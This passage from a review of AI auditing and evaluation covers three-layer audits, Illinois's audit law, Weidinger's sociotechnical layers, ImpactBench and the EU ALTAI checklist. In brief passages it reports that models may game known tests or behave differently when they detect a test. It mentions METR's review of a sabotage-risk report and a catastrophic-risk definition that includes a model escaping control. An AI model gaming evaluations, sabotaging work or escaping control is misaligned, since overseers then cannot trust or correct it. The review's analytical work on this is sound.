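Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and keep some methods private. This makes the tests harder to game, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor or compare two companies.

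Mökander and colleagues leave open who should do the audits, but describe five possibilities: private firms hired by the developer, a government agency, an industry body funded by its members, a non-profit, and an international organisation. A follow-up, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), recommends that technology companies eventually establish and fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission the audits. It also acknowledges that governance audits make sense as long as few organisations can train and distribute such models.

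Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, but they expect a purely private system to be inadequate. They base their proposal on financial auditing, where a separate body inspects the auditors, and they want an equivalent body for AI that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from this arrangement, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

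Financial auditing also shows how an auditor can have a conflict of interest when the company under audit pays it. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit could have cost Andersen its consulting income as well as its audit fee. Brundage and colleagues discuss having audits paid for by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy. They favour further study of payment by insurers and regulators but recommend no particular model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

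Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but their interest is limited to the losses they insure. They lose nothing, for example, if an applicant never learns why she was rejected and never sues.

### What outside evaluators can see

Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that auditing of the most capable AI systems, by their definition, did not yet exist. The field of outside evaluators was small, with probably a few hundred full-time staff. Most of them could only send prompts to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. They rarely if ever saw the training data or the model's internal workings, and they seldom had more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, to do their work.

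In Mökander and colleagues' scheme, that much access is enough for an application audit. A model audit requires access to the parameters and training data, and a governance audit also requires access to the company's files and staff. Evaluators have therefore been testing models with access that, under this scheme, is sufficient only for auditing applications.

Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. For each evaluation, the developer negotiates a confidential contract that can limit the scope of the work and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Brundage and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, and the secrecy of the contracts would make that difficult.

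METR, a non-profit, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage people's work. METR also saw unpublished material, including an unredacted safety document, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they don't think current methods make this possible.

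The governance audit is the least developed of the three layers. Developers hire conventional security auditors, whose methods are well established, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. Application audits have some legal backing. For example, New York City requires independent audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions.

No one appears to have published an attempt to run all three audits on one system. METR's review came closest to combining layers, because it covered both evidence about the models and the company's method of assessing risk, but it did not extend to a product built by another firm. The scheme's main claim, that coordinated audits catch what separate ones miss, is therefore still untested. This is common in the field. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability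 mechanisms without measuring how well they work.

### The Illinois audit requirement

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both face audits, supported the bill (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). California and New York already had AI safety laws, but neither state's law includes a similar audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

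The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. A company that trains an equally capable model below the computing threshold is exempt. Brundage and colleagues instead define the most advanced systems by capability, because it relates more directly to risk than computing power does.

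The Act deals with several of the problems that Mökander and colleagues left open:

- Access: the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
- Independence: neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
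- Output: the auditor reports on compliance, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These are stronger terms than most evaluators have had. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting to the developer, as Andersen did to Enron. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards, which barely exist yet for AI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

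In the three-layer scheme, this is a governance audit. The auditor checks whether the company has tested its models and acted on the results as it promised in its framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to retest the models or examine any product built on them. The company writes the framework itself. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including security and incident response, but lets the company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

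### Which effects the audits leave out

The Illinois audits will mainly cover severe safety risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If the recruitment assistant wrongly turned away 100,000 applicants, the Illinois auditor would not have to mention it. The single-incident requirement also excludes most systemic effects.

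Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the facilitation of self-harm. They checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI or did no very significant harm. But such a database is poorly suited to detecting gradual changes, such as a profession slowly losing its skills, because nobody files incident reports about them. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out such changes, along with economic transformation, though they don't oppose audits that cover them.

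Mökander and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that if a good model puts translators out of work, the technology has not failed, and social and political reform is a better response than an audit. That is reasonable for employment as a whole, but less convincing for harms that arise because many companies use the same model. If fifty recruitment products share one weakness, each application auditor sees only one product's results, and the model auditor has finished before any of the products goes on sale. The developer could see the pattern by comparing logs from all fifty, so the feedback in the fifth step may be the scheme's best chance of detecting a systemic effect.

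The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers some of the social harms on Brundage and colleagues' list, while the California and New York laws cover none. Companies that sign the code must have outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified evaluators.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives auditors a wider task. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. Search Engine Journal puts ChatGPT's search audience in the EU at about 159 million people a month; the threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI must now assess and reduce systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, democracy and public health. It must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit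 and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, so the first audit has not yet taken place. The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, so it would not cover a recruitment assistant that another firm builds on the same model.

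## Evaluating capability, human interaction and systemic impact

While Mökander and colleagues divide an audit by the object under examination, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide evaluation by how much of a system's surroundings the evaluator considers (*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, 2023). Their capability layer covers a system's outputs and components. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, economies and the natural environment. They wrote about generative AI but think the framework may also suit other kinds of AI.

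### Why safety depends on context

The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers at closed, predictable plants handling hazardous materials used to list the ways each component could fail and treat the combined lists as an assessment of the whole plant. Weidinger and colleagues draw on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that this method stops working once software and people can interact in many different ways. An accident can then happen without any part failing. For example, a hospital scale that shows pounds and a dosing program that expects kilograms may both work as designed, but together they produce more than twice the right dose.

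A language model that gives fewer false answers can still misinform more people. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 health questions. One gives 50 false answers but links to its sources, and users believe only 10 of them. The other gives 20 false answers in a confident tone, and users believe 18. A test that only counted false answers would rank the second chatbot as safer.

The boundaries between layers are gradual. If a system works worse for one group of users, that group may later bear more of its effects on society. People also affect the system, because the opinions of those who rate a model's answers during training shape its outputs. The layers do not have to be evaluated in order, since an economist can study the effects of a comparable technology before anyone has trained the new model.

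### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as a case study. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system's output is false. Automated tests compare its statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, and human raters check whether the cited sources support them. These tests go out of date quickly on subjects where knowledge is changing, as happened with Covid-19.

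Whether an output is false is also a poor guide to how harmful it is, since few people would believe a video of a cat scuba diving. Evaluators therefore need to assess how credible the output looks and whether it concerns a sensitive subject, such as a coming election. Software can score the realism of an image, but critics have found that some of these scores match human judgement poorly.

At the human interaction layer, researchers show the output to participants and measure whether they can recognise falsehoods and whether their beliefs change. They can test remedies, such as labels, in the same way. Earlier research suggests that labelling some content as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A developer could therefore label most synthetic images correctly and still make users more likely to be fooled by the rest, which a test of the labels' accuracy would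 not reveal.

At the systemic layer, researchers examine whether trust in the media falls and whether false content builds up in shared sources of knowledge. They can survey a population's trust over several years, or measure how much AI-generated false content a representative sample of people encounters. They can also compare places with different access to a generative AI system. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that made this comparison for activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

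The layers combined in May 2023, when an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that the system could produce such an image, but not that the outlets would publish the story without checking it.

### Who should evaluate each layer

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it, though they want every party to share some of the work.

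| Layer | Methods | Mainly responsible | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks (standard tests with scores), human ratings, deliberate attempts to provoke failures | Model developers | Leaves out who uses the system and for what |
| Human interaction | Experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | Application developers | Small studies miss small effects, and monitoring rarely isolates causes |
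| Systemic impact | Pilots, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments, civic groups and other outsiders | Evidence about causes is weak or arrives late |

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a shorter account for the company's website, also gives public authorities a role in the middle layer.

This division assigns outsiders the layer on which they often have the least data. Governments can use public statistics, but the records of what people ask a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such records put application developers in a key position to study systemic impact, but they do not say how an outsider would obtain them. The division is also convenient for model developers like Google DeepMind, because it leaves them mainly responsible for the kind of testing they already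 do most. As in Mökander and colleagues' scheme, a deployer that buys a finished product has no clear place.

### The 2023 survey of evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that contained an evaluation and gave results from applying it to a generative AI system. They then classified each evaluation by output type, risk area and layer.

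Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters dealt with text. The team found four public evaluations of audio and none of video. Stereotyping and similar harms were among the more popular subjects, but 60 of the 83 evaluations covered only text, and 17% examined only the association of occupations with men or women.

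These figures reflect what one company's researchers knew of the field in 2023. People who build AI systems probably know more benchmarks than studies of labour markets or the media, so the survey may have missed some systemic work. It also left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. Each evaluation counted once, whether it was an automated test that takes an afternoon or a year of observation in a hospital, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much effort went into each layer.

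In a follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024), the same researchers and three others reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that most focused on the model and ignored its context. Because so many of the same people worked on both papers, this is not an independent check on the earlier finding.

### What developers report about social impact

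*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which Reuel and colleagues first published in November 2025, is more recent and covers a narrower subject. The team collected developers' release reports and later evaluations between July and October 2025. Annotators scored how much detail these documents gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.

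Half of the developers' release reports contained nothing on sensitive content, 67% contained nothing on bias and 83% contained nothing on privacy. These omissions explain part of the gap between the average scores of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outsiders. A developer that wrote nothing about privacy received a zero, whereas an outside study entered the collection only if it contained an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their search for outside studies. The scores measure detail rather than soundness, so they do not show that the outsiders' results were more accurate.

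The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The number of models in each quarter is small, but the decline is hard to excuse because developers had clearly known how to report these costs. Meta's reporting on bias also declined, from detailed evaluations with its early language models to vague mentions with its most recent release.

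Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing about it to avoid looking bad. Evaluations tended to happen when they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The sample is too small, and includes too few people from outside Europe and North America, to show how common these motives are, but the accounts are consistent with the decline in the scores.

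Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so their study cannot show whether the share of evaluations covering systemic impact has grown since 2023. Most of the evaluations they counted belong to the capability layer. Even when a field has hundreds of capability tests, a typical developer may run few of them on its own model or not publish the results.

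### What simulated users can show

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, present the most ambitious recent attempt to test human interaction. ImpactBench replaces human participants with language models:

1. The team collects behaviours to look for from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. There are 809, of which 460 are helpful and 349 harmful.
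2. For each behaviour, a language model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version.
3. Another model plays the user for up to six turns. At set points it applies pressure, for example by mentioning a deadline or rejecting the last answer.
4. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harm, from 29.8% to 68.4%, than for helpful behaviour. The weakest area was learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. When the student pressed further, the model wrote the entire essay and described it as "ready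 to paste in".

Simulation lets researchers put every model under similar pressure and test how models treat a teenager in crisis without involving a real one. It can also reveal failures that develop during a conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra began by helping a simulated user weigh a job offer, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it said to turn the offer down. It later said that it had been too certain. An evaluator who saw only the first or last reply would have missed the failure. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) similarly criticises conventional tests for being static and for assuming that every user has the same experience.

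But the users in these conversations are simulated, so they cannot benefit or suffer. A simulated student has no skill to lose, and a researcher cannot test what it remembers a month later. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore call their measures proxies for human impact. They also warn against using the failure rates to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios are stress tests. Internal reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of a sample of conversations. Six turns are too few for a user to become dependent on a chatbot, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The team also tested models without the safeguards and settings of finished products.

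The scoring raises further doubts. On four behaviours that several outside experts reviewed, the judge model matched the majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, a kappa of 0.667. The experts agreed less with each other, with pairs giving the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the behaviour. They disagreed most about whether a model had supported a learner properly, so the low scores for learning depend partly on a standard the experts dispute. In one benchmark, on models intruding in users' planning, all ten models failed every test of harmful behaviour. The team wants to check the scoring rules before attributing the failures to the models.

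GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged the tests, and Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, were also among the ten models tested. They came second and third on helpful behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that models from the same family can share blind spots when they evaluate each other. The rankings do not prove favouritism, but repeating the tests with a judge from outside the ten would help to establish whether there was any.

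ImpactBench is better understood as a detailed capability test of how models treat people. It isn't a human interaction evaluation by Weidinger and colleagues' definition, because that layer always requires human participants. In 2023 they considered simulated participants too immature to support decisions about releasing a system.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes FRAME, a programme in which people carry out tasks with an AI system in a controlled setting and report what happens, rather than rating its answers. Participants can notice problems that nobody has written a metric for. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also want evidence from real users to accompany their simulations.

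### Why systemic effects are hard to trace

Systemic evaluation has trouble tracing effects to their causes even within a product, because different parties control the components behind a single answer. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup. Once the ingredients have blended, a person who dislikes the taste may be unable to tell which one caused it, and the cause may be the combination. Access to the model's parameters helps only a little if the surrounding software remains closed. AI agents make tracing harder because they can choose different tools each time they run, so the chain of components that caused an effect may no longer exist when an investigator looks for it.

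A system's effects on society are hard to isolate because other things change at the same time. Suppose the share of people who trust the news falls from 40% to 35% in the three years after chatbots become common. An election, a scandal at a broadcaster or a change in social media could also explain the fall, and there may be no similar country without chatbots for comparison. Researchers sometimes use a natural experiment, such as a law that delays a system's release in one region. They then have to assume that the law affected trust only through the delay, which is hard to verify.

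Some harms are too small to detect in an experiment but large across a population. If a system raises the yearly risk of an eating disorder from 1% to 1.1%, a year-long trial with 1,000 people in each group would have, on average, about 10 cases in one group and 11 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 100,000 more cases a year.

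Pilots can overstate a system's benefits. If a tenth of job applicants get a writing assistant, they may win more interviews. Once everyone has it, that advantage can disappear, and employers may stop relying on cover letters. In that case, the pilot would have measured the early advantage accurately but wrongly predicted the effect of wider use.

Systemic effects are also hard to evaluate because they take time and wide use to appear. Researchers suspected a link between social media and teenage eating disorders, for example, long before they had evidence for it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an assessment made after the effects appear is too late to prevent the harm it measures, and that by then society may find it hard to give up the technology.

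Data on outcomes are often missing too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the national AI safety institutes have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access.

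When investigators get access to a system's records, they can establish how it was used. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups challenged a face-recognition system that authorities could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the courts ultimately ruled the system unconstitutional. A test of how accurately the software recognised faces would not have uncovered those searches.

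### Whether to evaluate models or impacts

Several recent papers argue that evaluators should spend less effort on models and more on what happens after deployment. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) objects that current methods test outputs rather than outcomes, and that models are increasingly able to game the tests. *CIRCLE* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's immediate outputs from their secondary effects on everyday life. As a result, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), managers choosing a system for their organisation cannot tell whether it will save work or just move it to another part of the process.

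Economists and medical researchers have long used methods for measuring impacts. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) argues that evaluating a deployed model is closer to causal inference, the study of what difference an intervention makes, than to running a benchmark. A company could give an AI assistant to randomly chosen teams and compare their errors, overtime and staff turnover with those of the other teams. Such a trial would work well for effects that are common, appear within months and can be reversed.

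Relying on outcome data works badly for harms that should not happen even once. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, its developer cannot responsibly wait for that data. Testing before release is also cheaper. Weidinger and colleagues cite the safety engineering principle that the cost of fixing a hazard rises steeply the later it is found. Developers can inspect the training data, or test a small early version, before they pay to train the full model.

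The technology scholar David Collingridge observed that early evaluators have the most influence over a technology but the least information about its effects, while later evaluators have the reverse. Developers can ease this problem by updating software after release, but they can't remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, which early testing can miss because it may show up only in real use.

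Few of the critics want to abandon model testing, and Neumann and Singh want their approach to complement it. The dispute is mainly over where additional time and funding should go, and the critics have the better case. Capability is already the best-supplied layer of evaluation, while the human interaction and systemic impact layers still lack basic records of what happened to people. Staged release is a partial compromise, because a hospital or public office can use a system under close observation before others adopt it, though results from a pilot may not hold at scale.

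Outcome data would also make pre-release tests more useful. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on safety work in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that metrics must apply to real-world performance and need repeated refinement. ImpactBench, for example, ranks models by how well they avoid doing students' work for them. Schools could randomly assign students to a high-ranked or a low-ranked model and give everyone the same exam, without AI, at the end of term. If students with the high-ranked model learned no more than the others, the benchmark would need a different measure of learning.

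## The European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is the best-known assessment list in Europe. A group of experts advising the European Commission released it in July 2020. Organisations can complete it online and receive a chart of their strengths and weaknesses.

### From ethics guidelines to a questionnaire

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines containing seven requirements for trustworthy AI, along with a draft list of questions for putting them into practice.

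In June 2019, the group invited organisations to test the draft, as AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reported. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* describes the pilot's fifty in-depth interviews with companies, separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and online forum for good practice.

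*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes the resulting changes. The final version is shorter and more plainly worded, with less overlap, fewer ambiguous adjectives, and a clear distinction between legal obligations and advice. These changes make the list easier to complete, but interviews and surveys could not show whether two teams would assess the same system alike.

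### From answers to a chart

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), by Borg, Bronson and colleagues, describes a trial of the list in the car industry. They numbered the list's questions for the trial and counted 69, excluding follow-ups.

| Requirement | Numbered questions | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | Can someone safely stop the system? |
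| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | Has the team defined the risks of each use? |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | Can people flag privacy problems? |
| Transparency | 5 | Can the team trace which data led to a decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Is there a strategy for avoiding unfair bias? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | Does the system affect people's work? |
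| Accountability | 8 | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team of developers, data scientists, purchasing and legal staff, managers, and the employees who will work with the system. On the website, the team describes the system in the white questions, and its answers to the blue ones generate recommendations. Red text marks where the team can rate its own compliance. These ratings run from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023).

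The welfare office with the benefit-ranking model would begin by stating that the model guides caseworkers' decisions about claimants. Under transparency, it would answer the question "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" In ALTAI's vocabulary, the users are the caseworkers and the claimants are "subjects", so the office could answer yes without having told claimants anything. If it answered no, it could expect a recommendation to explain the model's scores to caseworkers, and perhaps to survey them on whether they understood. It would then rate its own transparency, say as 2.

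When the team has finished, the website draws a radar chart with one axis for each requirement and lists its recommendations. The developers have not published how each answer contributes to the chart, and accounts differ on what a high score means. The expert group describes the chart as showing how well a system adheres to each requirement, which suggests that a high score is good, but Rajamäki and colleagues write that a high score corresponds to a high number of recommendations. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the related criticism that ALTAI has no criterion for assessing the answers.

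### What the list requires of an organisation

ALTAI is voluntary. Developers and deployers can use it, including deployers that bought their system, and they may drop questions that don't fit or add their own. Regulators are not involved. Only the organisation sees the results. It does not have to file or publish its answers, and it can launch the system whatever the results. The experts do not guarantee that a system with good results meets the seven requirements. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has included ALTAI in its ethics self-assessment.

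In a notice, the High-Level Expert Group on AI still calls the website a prototype and asks visitors not to enter personal information or intellectual property. A company that follows this advice may struggle to describe its product in the text boxes.

The experts also advise organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces one of the suggested questions: "Does the AI system potentially negatively discriminate against people on any basis?" Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) note in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that private companies seldom carried out such assessments at the time. They also object that the result has no effect on the ALTAI chart, so a system that violates someone's rights can still get a respectable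 score. The AI Act has since made a rights assessment compulsory for some deployers.

### Work, democracy and the environment

Most downstream societal effects fall under the sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being. Two of its eight numbered questions concern the environment, five concern work and skills, and one concerns society and democracy.

The environmental part includes the question "Are there potential negative impacts of the AI system on the environment?" Organisations that find such impacts should look for ways to reduce them over the system's whole life. On employment, the experts ask, "Does the AI system impact human work and work arrangements?" According to Rajamäki and colleagues' summary, organisations should then reduce the harm to workers, make sure people understand the effects, and offer retraining if the system could erode workers' skills. The broadest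 question, which has three follow-ups, is "Could the AI system have a negative impact on society at large or democracy?" In the 2019 draft, the experts also wanted organisations to consider people whom a system affects indirectly.

An organisation completing ALTAI has to give no evidence beyond its own answers, which it selects from a menu or writes as text. It can report that its environmental impact is low without supplying an electricity bill, or that its staff are well informed without supplying a survey. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* shows how a stricter version might work. It matches ALTAI's requirements with records that a healthcare provider could produce and an outsider could check, such as penetration-testing reports for robustness and escalation policies for human oversight.

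The welfare office should answer yes to the question about work, because its caseworkers have stopped reading files that the model did not flag. It might well answer no to the question about democracy, because it sees only its own checks. That question is broad enough to cover systemic effects, but a single deployer rarely has the data to answer it.

In trials, teams have often had little to say about the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a prototype that uses radar and a camera to brake for pedestrians, imagining that a supplier was developing it for a carmaker. The eight authors produced a single assessment. Two drafted it, two others refined it from an ethics perspective, and the rest checked it from an industry perspective. They could use most of the list, but they marked every question on this requirement as not applicable.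 They acknowledged that self-driving cars might put truck drivers out of work or prevent accidents, but said that a driver-assistance system has only a marginal and indirect influence on such things.

That is reasonable for one supplier. But the carmaker could say the same about one model of car, and then nobody in the supply chain would answer the questions.

Rajamäki and colleagues tried ALTAI on three pilot projects in healthcare for people over 60, which included detecting falls and guiding physical exercises at home. The leader of each pilot completed the list, and the researchers discussed the results with the teams in online workshops. The pilots received 43 recommendations on fairness and 11 on well-being. Only one of the 11 went to all three pilots. It advised them to reduce the system's environmental impact and enter competitions for AI solutions to environmental problems, although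 a fall detector probably affects family carers much more than the climate.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026), which describes a system that estimates people's ages from dental X-rays, also addresses well-being mainly through environmental concerns. The system scored lowest on human agency (3.66) and well-being (3.75). In response to the assessment, the developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy and wrote about the system's environmental footprint. Neither measure would help a young defendant if a court relied on a wrong estimate of their age.

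The tool does not always give recommendations on requirements that score low. For the industrial voice assistant in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, well-being and human oversight scored lower than the other requirements, but the tool gave no recommendations on either. In the healthcare pilots, technical robustness had the worst result overall, but two of the three teams received no recommendations on it.

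Shortening the list can remove the societal questions altogether. *An abbreviated assessment list* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021) reduces ALTAI to 15 questions for a quick check and links three of them to well-being: whether users get help with the system, whether people can get the service without it, and how open the design process was. The second would matter to a benefit claimant, but none of the three covers jobs, democracy or the environment.

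### What reviewers would change

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the online tool as a whole rather than trying it on one system. They welcomed the move from abstract principles to specific procedures and considered the tool's scope broad, although it leaves out effects on market competition. One of their main objections was that the tool doesn't account for how risky a system is, so software that assigns aircraft seats has to meet the same standard as software that controls the flight.

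The tool also does not account for an organisation's size or experience with AI. A startup may get a low score that is reasonable for its stage, and then prefer not to publish it. Radclyffe and colleagues would let organisations compare themselves with their peers, as credit ratings and car safety ratings do. They also think independent assessors could suggest improvements that a self-assessing team would miss.

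Borg and colleagues want separate versions of the list for design, development and operation, along with examples for each industry and less repetition. The expert group had tried to remove overlaps after the pilot, but Borg and colleagues still found that most of the accountability questions repeated ones about safety or transparency. They also point out that developers have to state their definition of fairness without suggested definitions to choose from.

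Participants in the healthcare pilots thought the tool was easy to use but found its recommendations long, repetitive and difficult to apply, so Rajamäki and colleagues wrote a shorter list of their own. In *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, Stahl and Leach (2022) tested ALTAI in a field that applies computing to brain research. Rajamäki and colleagues report that some researchers in that study were unsure whether the list's definitions covered their work. Stahl and Leach conclude that such assessments are most likely to succeed when organisations combine them with other approaches.

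The most concrete proposals come from Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. They work at a research institute in Bratislava and have guided several organisations through ethics assessments. They would keep ALTAI as the core of the process and add three things:

- a map of everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, showing how much each group could gain or lose and how aware of this it is;
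- a map of where the data come from and where they go, because a source that people once accepted, such as public web pages, may no longer be acceptable;
- a table of risks that gives the likelihood and impact of each, the groups it affects most, and a countermeasure.

A team using ALTAI might be advised to "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system". The risk table leads to more specific advice. For a face-recognition system, Gavornik and colleagues listed the risk that people could not avoid being identified, rated its likelihood at 5 out of 5 and its impact at 4, and suggested that buildings have a separate entrance for conventional access.

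The first addition matters most for downstream effects, since a team that has named the people it affects is less likely to overlook them. But Gavornik and colleagues support their proposals with their own experience and did not compare teams with and without the additions. The team also still chooses the numbers in the risk table, and a colleague who rated the likelihood of forced identification at 2 would give it a much lower priority.

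### Four assessments of one recommender

Borg and colleagues produced a single joint assessment, and Rajamäki and colleagues had one person assess each pilot, so neither trial could show whether different assessors would have reached the same result. In August 2026, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF presented a study with several assessors, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*.

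The system was a product recommender on a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods. The company that runs the website had bought the recommender ready-made. It suggests items based on what users browse and buy and on their demographic characteristics. To agree on what they were assessing, the researchers mapped a buyer's path through the service and marked where the recommender came in.

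The three authors were the analysts, with expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They read the ALTAI documentation together, practised separately on the questions about human oversight, and discussed anything unclear. Each then completed the full list alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee at the company completed a fourth assessment together.

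| Assessor | Transparency | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Fairness 0, privacy moderate, the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | Mostly about 3, robustness about 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | Well-being about 3.5 to 4, accountability about 3, fairness below 1 |
| Company | About 4 | Privacy about 4, the rest about 1 to 1.5 |

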